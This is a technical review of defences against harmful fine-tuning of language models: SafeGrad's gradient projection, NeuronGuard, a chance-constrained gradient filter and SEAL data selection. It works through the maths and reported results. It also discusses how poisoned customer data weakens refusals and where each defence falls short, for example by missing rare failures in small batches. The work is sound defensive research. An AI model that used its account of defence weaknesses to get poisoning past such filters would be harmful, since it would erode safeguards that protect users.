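Suppose the task gradient is (3, −4) and the safety gradient is (1, 2). Their dot product is 3 − 8 = −5, so they conflict. The squared length of the safety gradient is 5, so the projection subtracts −5/5 = −1 times the safety gradient from the task gradient. This gives (3, −4) + (1, 2) = (4, −2), whose dot product with (1, 2) is zero. Adding the safety gradient then gives (5, 0).

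To a first approximation, a plain task step lowers the task loss by $25\eta$ but raises the safety loss by $5\eta$, while the SafeGrad step lowers the task loss by $15\eta$ and the safety loss by $5\eta$. These figures assume plain gradient descent. The experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight and can bring back some of the conflict.

The projection comes from research on training one model for several tasks at once. When two tasks' gradients conflict, *PCGrad*, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), removes from each gradient the part that conflicts with the other. SafeGrad changes only the task gradient, which gives safety priority.

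### How projection differs from a fixed penalty

Substituting the projection into the update shows how SafeGrad relates to an ordinary penalty. When there is a conflict, the combined gradient equals

$$g_{\text{task}} + \left(\lambda + \frac{|g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}|}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\right) g_{\text{safe}}.$$

This is the gradient of a penalised loss whose safety weight rises with the conflict, from 1 to 2 in the example. The increase equals the absolute value of the cosine times the length of the task gradient divided by the length of the safety gradient, so it can become very large when the safety gradient is short.

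The earlier model with a single weight shows how SafeGrad behaves over a whole run. Let the safety loss be $\theta^2$ and the task loss $(\theta-6)^2$, with the aligned model at $\theta=0$. A fixed penalty with weight 1 settles at $\theta=3$, where the safety loss is 9. With a learning rate of 0.1, SafeGrad first moves to $\theta=1.2$, because the safety gradient is zero at the start and can't conflict with the task gradient. After that, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so the projection removes the whole task gradient. The safety gradient then shrinks $\theta$ by a fifth at every step, towards zero.

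A model with one weight therefore learns nothing under SafeGrad. A language model has millions of weights, and SafeGrad relies on having enough directions in which the model can learn the task without changing the safety loss. The chance constraint of Entesari and Fazlyab instead allows a limited amount of safety loss.

This strict priority may explain why SafeGrad is not very sensitive to $\lambda$. When Yi and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 100, the harmful score fell only from 4.40% to 3.40%, while accuracy fell from 93.92% to 92.78%. In the single-weight model, $\lambda$ affects how fast the weight returns to zero but not where it ends up.

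Little theory exists on whether such training converges in a real model. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex losses. Language models' losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover them.

### A safety loss that starts at zero

The safety gradient could come from ordinary SFT on refusals. Yi and colleagues prefer to compare the model's predictions with those of the aligned model on the safety dataset, using the KL divergence:

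$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

SFT trains the model only on the particular words of a written refusal, while the KL loss trains it to match the aligned model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. With only ten safety examples and a poison ratio of 10%, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with SFT. The SFT version needed about 100 examples to reach similar safety. Part of the difference may be because SFT teaches the model refusals from a dataset, whereas the KL loss preserves the ones the model would already give.

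It is plausible that ten examples are enough, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that safety gradients lie in a small number of directions and that a single example is enough to estimate the main one. Like SafeGrad, their method, SPF, removes the parts of a gradient that conflict with these directions.

The KL loss has an unusual consequence for a gradient filter. At the start of fine-tuning the model is identical to the aligned one, so the loss is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero too. No conflict is possible at the first step, even if every example in the batch is harmful. Springer and colleagues use the standard approximation for small weight changes $\Delta$,

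$$L_{\text{safe}} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta, \qquad g_{\text{safe}} \approx F\Delta,$$

where the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction of change alters the model's predictions. After one plain step, $\Delta = -\eta\, g_{\text{task}}$. If the next batch has the same task gradient, the dot product is

$$g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{task}}^{\top}F\,g_{\text{task}},$$

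which is never positive, because a Fisher matrix has no negative curvature. Any step that alters the model's predictions on safety prompts therefore makes a repeat of that step conflict with safety, whether the customer's data is harmful or not.

The KL version of SafeGrad therefore corrects drift only after it has begun. The first uncorrected steps probably matter little at the small learning rate Yi and colleagues used, 0.00001. A higher learning rate could weaken safety before the filter takes effect, since six steps on harmful data broke Llama-2's refusals in the experiments on an answer's first tokens. An SFT safety loss would usually have a nonzero gradient from the first step, because the aligned model rarely gives the dataset's exact refusals a probability of 1.

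### Experiments

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA for ten passes over the data. Both the poison and the safety dataset came from an enriched version of BeaverTails, and the 1,000 test prompts came from the BeaverTails test set, so the defence and the test again covered the same kinds of harm. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. Each cell below gives the harmful score, then task accuracy, averaged over the five poison ratios from 5% to 25%, in per cent:

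| Model and task | Plain SFT | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, SST-2 | 49.36 / 94.29 | 4.02 / 93.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B, AG News | 42.00 / 86.73 | 3.86 / 85.91 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 33.22 / 60.00 | 3.80 / 66.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 53.06 / 94.73 | 2.92 / 94.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 45.52 / 95.27 | 5.78 / 94.95 |

SafeGrad consistently reduces harm by a large amount across models. Among the other defences, PTST performed best for Gemma on SST-2, with a harmful score of 11.70% and accuracy of 93.39%. PTST trains the model without a safety system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and adds one only when people use the model.

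The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of how well the model learns. Yi and colleagues don't report accuracy before fine-tuning, and an aligned model can already do well on SST-2. The gain on GSM8K is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning on short worked solutions can make a capable model worse at arithmetic. In that case, a defence that limits how much the model learns from them would raise its score.

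SafeGrad uses much more computing resources than plain SFT. Yi and colleagues measured usage in gigabyte-hours, which multiply the memory a run uses by how long it uses it. Plain SFT took 7.32, SafeGrad with an SFT safety loss took 14.43, and SafeGrad with the KL loss took 27.71, almost four times as much as plain SFT. The KL version needs an extra pass through the frozen aligned model at every step. A provider could avoid much of this work by storing the aligned model's predictions, since neither that model nor the safety dataset changes during training.

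Such overhead ratios depend heavily on the implementation. Yi and colleagues report that Lisa uses 18.31 gigabyte-hours, two and a half times as many as plain SFT. Huang and colleagues found that it used only 8.3% more time and about 7% more memory than SFT for the same number of steps.

### What the projection contributes

SafeGrad differs from the simpler methods in three ways: it projects the task gradient, uses a KL safety loss, and gives safety more weight than SafeInstr does. The results at a poison ratio of 20% on SST-2 separate these changes only in part:

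| Method | Safety loss | Weight on safety relative to the task | Projection | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | None | 0 | No | 54.10 |
| SafeInstr | SFT on refusals | 0.1 | No | 32.70 |
| SafeGrad with SFT | SFT on refusals | 1 | Yes | 11.70 |
| SafeGrad | KL divergence | 1 | Yes | 4.40 |

SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples with 1,000 customer examples, so the safety examples contribute about a tenth as much to the average gradient as the customer examples do. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and adds its gradient at full weight. The fall from 32.70% to 11.70% could therefore come from projection, the tenfold increase in the weight on safety data, or both. The fall from 11.70% to 4.40% comes from changing the safety loss.

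Yi and colleagues do not report results for a KL penalty on the safety dataset without projection, so we cannot tell how much projection adds to the method. When Wang and colleagues developed PACT, they rejected a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary because, depending on its strength, it either failed to preserve safety or blocked learning. But they applied it to the customer's examples, and the aligned model is a poor reference when an example contains a harmful answer. A penalty on harmful prompts from a trusted dataset could work much better.

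Projection appears to change each gradient very little, given the measured cosines. At a cosine of −0.05, it removes a component 5% as long as the task gradient and leaves a remainder with 99.9% of the original length. Even at −0.16, the remainder has 98.7% of that length. If the two gradients are equally long, a cosine of −0.05 raises the effective safety weight only from 1 to 1.05, which is a small change given that a hundredfold increase in $\lambda$ barely affected the harmful score.

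Small cosines can still matter. Springer and colleagues show that a random direction in a space of $n$ dimensions has an average squared cosine of $1/n$ with any fixed direction. For a million trainable weights, a typical cosine would be about 0.001, so −0.05 is well beyond chance. To a first approximation, the removed component is the only part of the task gradient that changes the safety loss, so removing it can prevent all of the predicted harm with almost no effect on learning. That harm would otherwise build up over the roughly 1,000 steps of a run.

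The relative length of the gradients also matters. If the task gradient is 20 times as long as the safety gradient and their cosine is −0.05, projection doubles the effective safety weight. Such a difference in length could easily occur with the KL loss, whose gradient is tiny while the model stays close to the aligned one. Yi and colleagues do not report the gradients' lengths or which safety loss they used when measuring the cosines. Projection may be important to the full method, but the published results do not establish that it is.

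It is also unclear how well SafeGrad handles harmless data. The lowest poison ratio tested was 5%, and the cosine for purely harmless data averaged 0.02, so the filter would seldom make a strong correction. Since harmless data can weaken refusals too, a filter based on the cosine would miss some of the damage. The KL loss should do better, because its gradient opposes drift from any source.

### NeuronGuard and the choice of which gradient to correct

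*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same projection but picks at random which of the two gradients to correct. It is designed to resist attacks that come after training, such as jailbreak prompts or the removal of neurons (the network's internal units) that refusals depend on. During fine-tuning, it finds the 5% of neurons in each layer that best signal a harmful request, switches them off, and trains the model to refuse without them. It selects these neurons again every 200 steps, so the ability to refuse spreads across more of the network.

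NeuronGuard's safety loss conflicts with the task far more often than Yi and colleagues' measurements would suggest. Gao and colleagues found negative dot products in a large share of steps on SST-2, although the customer's data was harmless. NeuronGuard trains the model to refuse with part of the network disabled, which the model has not learned before, so the safety gradient is substantial from the beginning. The amount of conflict therefore depends on the safety loss as well as the data.

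*Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) describes PCGrad, an earlier multitask learning method, as choosing at random which gradient in each conflicting pair to correct. Gao and colleagues adopt this random choice so that they don't always correct the same objective's gradient.

The choice affects safety. In the earlier example, correcting the safety gradient (1, 2) against the task gradient (3, −4) gives (1.6, 1.2), and adding the task gradient gives (4.6, −2.8). The dot product of this sum with the original safety gradient is −1, so the step raises the safety loss, whereas SafeGrad's step lowers it. The combined step under Gao and colleagues' rule can therefore harm one objective, although they state that the rule always lets both make progress in directions that do not oppose each other.

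In their experiments the method worked well. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on SST-2, it cut the success rate of NeuroStrike, an attack that disables safety neurons, from 89% to 4%, while accuracy fell only from 93% to 92%. They also varied the projection while keeping the rest of the method:

| Gradient rule | SST-2 accuracy (%) | NeuroStrike success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 59 | 80 |
| Correct both gradients | 66 | 22 |
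| Correct one at random | 92 | 4 |

This is the closest published test of what projection adds, and the differences are very large and hard to explain. If the two gradients are equally long, correcting both gives an update in the same direction as the plain sum, only longer. Correcting one at random gives the same direction on average over many steps. If the gradients differ in length, both rules give extra weight to the shorter one, and correcting both does so twice as strongly. This geometry doesn't explain why accuracy would be near the 50% expected from guessing under two of the rules and normal under the third. The runs without projection may have failed for some other reason, such as an unsuitable learning rate for that version of the loss.

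Gao and colleagues trained only on harmless tasks, so their results do not show how well random correction would work if a user uploaded poisoned data. Random correction would leave the harmful part of the task gradient in place in about half of the steps where the task and safety gradients conflict.

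## A chance constraint that corrects each gradient step

SafeGrad removes every conflict with safety, even while the model is still as safe as it was before fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab's method, published in September 2026, allows a set amount of safety loss and corrects a training step only if the step would exceed that amount. They use a chance constraint, which limits the share of safety examples that get noticeably worse, because they argue that an average can hide a few severe failures.

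### What an average can hide

For a safety example with prompt $x_i$ and safe answer $y_i$, they define the degradation as

$$\Delta_i(\theta) = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the aligned model's weights. It is positive if fine-tuning has made the safe answer less probable. A degradation of 0.1 means that the probability of the whole answer has fallen to 90.5% of its original value. This is a small change, because a 100-token answer reaches it if each token loses only 0.1% of its probability.

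Suppose a provider limits the average degradation to 0.1. If 2% of the examples have a degradation of 5 and the rest have none, the average is 0.1 and the model passes, but the safe answers to that 2% of prompts have become 148 times less probable.

Entesari and Fazlyab prove the general case. Let $\mu$ be the limit on the average degradation and $\tau$ a larger degradation that the provider considers unacceptable. For any share $\alpha$ with $\alpha\tau < \mu$, the average can stay within $\mu$ even though a share $\alpha$ of the examples degrades by more than $\tau$. They prove this by assigning that share a degradation slightly above $\tau$ and all other examples zero, so the average is only slightly above $\alpha\tau$.

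If no degradation is negative, Markov's inequality limits the share of examples with degradation above $\tau$ to at most the average degradation divided by $\tau$. Keeping the average at or below $\alpha\tau$ therefore keeps that share within $\alpha$. An average limit of $\mu$ can allow a larger share only when $\alpha\tau < \mu$.

### The chance constraint and its upper bound

The chance constraint requires that

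$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i(\theta) > \tau\} \le \alpha,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so at most 5% of the safety examples may degrade by more than 0.1. The constraint counts how many examples cross the threshold and ignores how far they go. Taken literally, it would let 5% of the safe answers become arbitrarily improbable.

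Gradient descent can't use this count, which stays flat and then jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the indicator with a function $\phi$ that is never smaller than it, which gives the constraint value

$$c(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(\Delta_i(\theta) - \tau) - \alpha \le 0.$$

Their experiments use a ramp, $\phi(z) = \max(0, 1+\beta z)$, where $\beta$ sets the slope. The ramp is above 1 for every example over the threshold and never below 0, so its average is at least the true violation rate. A model that meets the new limit therefore also meets the chance constraint.

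*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of chance-constrained optimisation, describes the ramp as the least conservative of the standard convex bounds. The ramp corresponds to a limit on the average of the worst cases, so any model that meets the limit here has an average degradation of at most $\tau$ among its worst 5% of safety examples. This gives some control over severity, which the count lacks. Entesari and Fazlyab also describe an exponential bound, $\phi(z) = e^{\beta z}$, a type that *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) describes as more conservative.

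### Finding the closest safe direction

Write each training step as $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta d$, where plain training uses the direction $d = -g_{\text{task}}$. The filter looks for the direction closest to the plain one that keeps the constraint value under control:

$$\min_d\; \tfrac12\lVert d + g_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla c \cdot d \le -\kappa\, c.$$

The left side of the condition is the rate at which $c$ changes along $d$. Inside the limit, $c$ is negative and may rise, but more slowly as it approaches zero. Outside the limit, $c$ must fall. The constant $\kappa$ controls how fast $c$ may rise in the first case and how fast it must fall in the second.

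If the plain direction meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest permitted direction lies on the edge of the permitted region, and the shortest way there runs along $\nabla c$. The solution must therefore have the form $d = -g_{\text{task}} - \lambda\nabla c$. Putting this into the condition, with equality, gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\kappa\, c - \nabla c\cdot g_{\text{task}}}{\lVert\nabla c\rVert^2}.$$

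The current gradients and the constraint value determine the size of the correction, so the provider does not have to tune a penalty weight.

When the model is exactly on the limit, $c = 0$ and the term with $\kappa$ disappears. The direction becomes

$$d = -\left(g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot\nabla c}{\lVert\nabla c\rVert^2}\,\nabla c\right),$$

which is SafeGrad's projection with $\nabla c$ as the safety gradient. Away from the limit the methods differ. The filter tolerates some conflict while the model is inside the limit. Outside the limit, it may push the model back even if the task gradient does not conflict with safety. Unlike the filter, the method of Yi and colleagues also adds the safety gradient at every step.

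Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa = 1/\eta$, the inverse of the learning rate. To first order, a step changes $c$ by $\eta\,\nabla c\cdot d$, and the condition keeps this change at or below $-\eta\kappa c = -c$. The predicted constraint value after the step is therefore at most zero, so a single step should remove the whole violation.

In the earlier single-weight model, with the best task weight at 6 and the safety loss limited to 1, the filter brings the weight to the limit, whereas SafeGrad drove it back towards zero. Here $c = \theta^2 - 1$, and a learning rate of 0.1 gives a $\kappa$ of 10. At $\theta = 0$ the slope of $c$ is zero, so the filter predicts no change in safety, and a plain step takes the weight to 1.2, beyond the limit. The first-order prediction can therefore miss a violation before it happens. The next two steps bring the weight back to 1.017 and then 1.0001.

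In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply almost the same correction to the average safety loss. They take the task step first, measure the safety loss at the new weights, and then move the shortest distance that should bring the loss back within the limit. They cap this correction because dividing by the squared length of a very short gradient can produce a very large step. Entesari and Fazlyab's formula contains the same division, but they describe no cap.

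### A worked example with the main settings

The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. Suppose a safety batch contains four examples with degradations of 0, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30. The slope of the bound determines each example's weight in $\nabla c$:

| Degradation | Above 0.1? | Ramp value | Ramp slope | Exponential slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | Undefined (corner) | 3.7 |
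| 0.05 | No | 0.5 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 0.12 | Yes | 1.2 | 10 | 12.2 |
| 0.30 | Yes | 3.0 | 10 | 73.9 |

Two of the four examples exceed the threshold, so the true violation rate is 0.5. The ramp average is 4.7/4 = 1.175, and subtracting $\alpha$ gives a constraint value of 1.125. The filter therefore requires a step that lowers $c$.

The equal slopes follow from the choice of settings. Because $\beta\tau = 1$, the ramp simplifies:

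$$\max(0,\, 1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1)) = 10\max(0, \Delta_i).$$

The constraint in the main experiments is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\Delta_i) \le 0.005.$$

Entesari and Fazlyab do not draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from their formula and settings. The method still limits an average and gives the worst cases no extra weight. An example with a degradation of 0.30 adds more to the constraint value than one with 0.05, but both have the same weight in the correction. Entesari and Fazlyab describe the correction as emphasising examples near or above the threshold, but with these settings it does not.

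The limit of 0.005 on average degradation is exactly $\alpha\tau$, so it guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality, but only because it is very tight. The model would exceed this limit if every safety example degraded by 0.006, even though none would come near the threshold of 0.1. It would also exceed the limit if 5% of the examples degraded by 0.30 and the rest did not change, although the chance constraint allows this.

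The constraint still differs from a plain average in that improvements can't offset losses. Degradations of 0.30 and −0.30 have a plain average of zero, but their average in the constraint is 0.15. Examples that are safer than before also drop out of $\nabla c$, so the correction comes only from those that have become less safe.

An exponential bound would emphasise the worst cases, as the last column of the table shows, but it could not replace the ramp at these settings. An undamaged example would contribute $e^{-1} = 0.37$, far above the allowed average of 0.05, so even the aligned model would break the limit. The slope $\beta$ would have to be about 30 or more to meet it.

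### Other settings in the hyperparameter search

In general, the ramp starts to rise at a degradation of $\tau - 1/\beta$. Only if this number is positive does the method ignore small losses and concentrate on larger ones. Entesari and Fazlyab varied one setting at a time for Qwen-3.5-4B on SST-2, with a poison ratio of 0.5:

| Setting | Ramp starts at | Constraint value of the aligned model | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
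|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main settings | 0 | −0.05 | 32.0 | 92.0 |
| τ = 0 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 32.3 | 92.5 |
| τ = 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.85 | 31.1 | 92.5 |
| τ = 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 31.4 | 93.0 |
| τ = 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 35.0 | 93.5 |
| β = 1 | −0.90 | 0.85 | 30.3 | 92.5 |

The second and third columns follow from the formula. In four of the rows, the aligned model breaks the limit before fine-tuning begins, so the filter must make the safe answers more probable than they were at the start, which amounts to additional safety training. With $\beta = 1$, for example, a uniform improvement would have to make every safe answer about 2.3 times as probable.

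Only $\tau = 0.2$ ignores small losses and picks out examples that have degraded by more than 0.1. It had the highest harmful score and the highest accuracy in the search, as expected from a looser limit. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 changes only the allowed average, from 0.001 to 0.02. The harmful score stayed between 30.0% and 32.0% over that range, with no clear trend.

These differences are small. In the main experiment on the same task, the harmful score had a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points across three random seeds, while the search gives only one figure per setting. The experiments also don't test the same filter with a plain limit on the average, so they can support the filter as a whole but don't show that limiting the frequency of failures works better than limiting their average.

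### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee comes from control theory. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, study a general form of the same closest-direction problem. They prove that weights that move continuously stay within the limit if they start there, and return to it if they start slightly outside. For a single constraint, the proof requires $\nabla c$ to change without sudden jumps and to be nonzero on the limit.

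The ramp violates the second requirement at its corner. With the main settings, the corner is at zero degradation, where every safety example starts.

Real training also moves in separate steps. Muehlebach and Jordan (2021), in *On Constraints in First-Order Optimization*, analyse a closely related method and show that with separate steps, limiting the direction is no longer equivalent to limiting the position, so the weights can cross the limit. Their method can converge only if the learning rate times $\kappa$ is at most 1, and Entesari and Fazlyab's choice makes this product exactly 1. In numerical experiments, Allibhoy and Cortés found that a larger $\kappa$ narrows the range of step sizes that keep the weights within the limit.

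As with SafeGrad, AdamW rescales the steps, which creates another gap between the theory and the experiments. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which projects gradients to reduce needless refusals, also proves its results for plain gradient steps but trains with AdamW. The rescaling may have only a small effect on projection. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much of a removed direction returned to the final weight update, and the highest alignment was 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1.

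The term $\kappa c$ is more sensitive because its effect depends on its size. At the experiments' learning rate of 0.00001, $\kappa$ is 100,000, so a violation of 0.05 contributes 5,000 to the numerator of $\lambda$. If the task gradient has length 5, $\nabla c$ has length 50 and their cosine is −0.1, the conflict contributes only 25. The resulting correction is about 20 times as long as the task gradient, and nearly all of it serves to undo the existing violation.

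Plain gradient descent would apply this correction in full. If the training program passes it to AdamW as an ordinary gradient, AdamW will shrink it towards its usual step size, so one step will no longer remove the whole violation, though it will still point almost entirely in the safety direction. When $c$ is −0.05, the condition permits a conflict of up to 5,000, and the task step passes unchanged. With gradients of this size, the filter works much like a switch between task steps and safety steps. Lisa also alternates between the two, but on a fixed schedule.

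### Minibatch noise and the safety buffer

The guarantee assumes exact values of $c$ and $\nabla c$, but each training step estimates them from ten of the 5,000 safety examples. If 1% of the examples have degraded badly, about 90% of such batches contain none of them. A run of 2,000 steps uses each safety example about four times on average. Rare failures, the reason for the chance constraint, are therefore the hardest to detect. Corrections based on other examples may still help, since Zhang and colleagues found that safety gradients share a small number of directions.

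The opposite error is also common. If one example in a batch of ten degrades by just over 0.05, the batch exceeds the limit even if the other nine have not changed. The filter then corrects a loss only half as large as the threshold.

Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety buffer $\rho$ to the estimated constraint value, but they don't list a value for $\rho$. The buffer has the same effect as lowering $\alpha$ by $\rho$, so at the main settings it has to stay below 0.05, or the aligned model itself would be over the limit. A single example at the threshold adds 0.1 to the ramp average of a batch of ten, twice the largest possible buffer, so the buffer can't compensate for failures that are missing from the batch.

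### What the safety dataset leaves out

Even an exact calculation over all 5,000 examples would not guarantee safety on other prompts. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* notes that when a limit on the worst cases is calculated from a sample, it may not hold for the distribution the sample was drawn from.

The constraint also measures the probability of only one written answer, which is an imperfect sign of how the model will respond. Suppose the aligned model gives the first word of that answer a probability of 5%. Fine-tuning could shift most of the remaining 95% from other refusals to compliance without changing the measured degradation of that word.

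One experiment suggests that this matters. With the standard aligned version of Qwen-3.5-4B, the filter kept the harmful score near its starting level on SST-2. Entesari and Fazlyab then started from a safer version, aligned with a defence called Antibody, and the score rose from 20.4% to 37.8% despite the filter. They conclude that the probabilities of the safe answers do not fully capture the additional safety. They also note that $\tau$ is an absolute allowance and that they did not adjust it for the new starting model, so a tighter limit might have helped. They suggest extending the method by applying the constraint to a reward model's scores of the answers the language model generates.

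### Time per step

The filter needs a separate forward and backward pass on the safety batch. For Qwen-3.5-4B, the median step took 282 milliseconds, compared with 137 for plain SFT and 335 for SafeGrad. Memory use was 16.7 GB, compared with 14.5 GB for plain SFT and 26.1 GB for SafeGrad. For each safety example, the chance constraint needs only one stored number, the aligned model's log-probability of the answer, whereas SafeGrad's KL loss needs full next-token distributions.

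Entesari and Fazlyab also tested a version that needs less computation, based on *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), their earlier work with other researchers on making models forget chosen material. It trains on $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda c$ in a single backward pass. After each step, it raises $\lambda$ if the model is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. The penalty therefore grows only after a violation, while the filter is designed to prevent one at every step. On GSM8K, this version had a harmful score of 38.0%, compared with 30.3% for the filter. On SST-2, the two were about equal.

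## SEAL, which learns which training examples to keep

SEAL filters the customer's data before fine-tuning begins, whereas SafeGrad and the chance constraint accept all of the data and correct the training steps it produces. SEAL learns a weight for every training example and drops the examples with the lowest weights. The provider then runs ordinary SFT on the rest. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose *SEAL* for fine-tuning services and for datasets too large to check by hand.

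### Two nested training problems

Let $z_1,\dots,z_N$ be the customer's examples and $z^{\text{safe}}_1,\dots,z^{\text{safe}}_M$ the safety dataset. Each customer example has a selector parameter $\omega_i$, and a softmax turns these parameters into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\sigma_i(\omega) = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_j}}.$$

Let $\ell$ be the SFT loss averaged over an answer's tokens. The weighted task loss of a model $\theta$ is

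$$L_\omega(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_i \ell(\theta;z_i)\,\sigma_i(\omega),$$

and $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ is its average loss on the safety dataset. SEAL looks for the selector that solves

$$\min_\omega\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_\omega) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_\omega(\theta_\omega) = \min_\theta L_\omega(\theta).$$

SEAL solves a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning one problem nested inside another. The inner problem is to train a model, $\theta_\omega$, on the weighted customer data. The outer problem is to choose the weights so that this model fits the safety dataset well without having been trained on it. SEAL chooses all the weights together, based on their combined effect on the trained model, whereas GradShield and Antibody score or weight each example by its gradient.

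Solving the problem directly would mean training a language model to completion for every set of weights under consideration. Shen and colleagues avoid this by turning the inner problem into a penalty. For any model $\theta$, the penalty is the gap between its weighted loss and the lowest weighted loss that any model could reach:

$$p(\omega,\theta) = L_\omega(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_\omega(\theta').$$

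It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\theta$ solves the inner problem. SEAL then minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \gamma\, p(\omega,\theta)$$

over the model and the selector at the same time. The constant $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value holds the model closer to a true solution of the inner problem.

### The three updates

At each step, the training program draws a safety example $z^{\text{safe}}_i$ and a customer example $z_j$. It first updates the model on both:

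$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\big((1-\gamma)\nabla\ell(\theta;z^{\text{safe}}_i) + \gamma\,\sigma_j(\omega)\nabla\ell(\theta;z_j)\big).$$

A second, auxiliary model $\hat\theta$ trains only on the weighted customer data and stands in for the unknown minimum in the penalty:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta - \beta\,\sigma_j(\omega)\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;z_j).$$

The selector then compares the two models' losses on the customer example:

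$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\big(\ell(\theta;z_j) - \ell(\hat\theta;z_j)\big)\nabla\sigma_j(\omega).$$

The only difference between the models is that $\theta$ also has to fit the safety dataset. If $\theta$ predicts a customer's answer much worse than $\hat\theta$ does, learning that answer probably conflicts with the safety dataset, so SEAL lowers the example's weight. It raises the weight of examples that $\theta$ predicts better.

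Suppose there are two examples and both selector parameters are 0, so each example has a weight of 0.5. The program draws the first example and finds a loss gap of 2. The slope of $\sigma_1$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with respect to $\omega_1$ and −0.25 with respect to $\omega_2$. With a step size of 0.1, $\omega_1$ moves to −0.05 and $\omega_2$ to 0.05, and the softmax gives new weights of 0.475 and 0.525. The second example gains weight although the program did not draw it, because the weights always add up to 1.

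After two or three passes over the data, SEAL ranks the examples by weight and keeps the top $p$%. The final fine-tuning doesn't use the weights, so every kept example counts equally.

### A shortcut that removes the auxiliary model

Training a second language model takes extra memory, so Shen and colleagues also offer a version without it. They assume that a large enough model could fit every customer example with a loss near zero. The auxiliary loss then disappears from the selector update, which becomes

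$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\ell(\theta;z_j)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega).$$

This is the version behind their main results. It replaces the loss gap with the loss itself, so it can confuse difficulty with harm. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, work out the average effect of such updates. An example gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average of all the losses, and loses weight if it is above. In the table below, a difficult proof is harmless but hard for both models to predict, while a short harmful answer is easy to learn. The losses are invented, and the new weights follow from one update on each example, both computed from equal starting weights with a step size of 0.1:

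| Example | Loss of θ | Loss of auxiliary model | Gap | New weight, full version | New weight, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult proof | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Short harmful answer | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The full version favours the proof and the shortcut favours the harmful answer.

The assumption of near-zero loss is doubtful in practice. Shen and colleagues justify it for models with far more trainable weights than examples, but a model that makes only two or three passes over the data does not come close to memorising 112,000 answers. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B on the same dataset, and in one experiment its loss on that data was still 1.27. They list the assumption as a limitation of their own theory and note that without it, one may have to estimate the minimum loss through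 extra training and subtract it.

The assumption also undermines the selection problem it is meant to simplify. If one model fits every example perfectly, it minimises the weighted loss for any set of positive weights. Changing the weights therefore makes no difference to the inner problem until some of them reach zero, which softmax weights never do at finite parameters. Xiao and colleagues allow infinite parameters in their proofs, and then show that the best selector puts all its weight on examples compatible with the safety dataset.

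The settings bring the shortcut even closer to ranking by loss alone. In the Llama-3-8B experiment, $\gamma$ starts at 0 and rises by 0.03 with each of three passes, so the safety examples have at least 94% of the weight in every model update. This keeps $\theta$ close to a model trained on the safety dataset alone, and the selector ranks the customer's examples largely by how well such a model predicts their answers.

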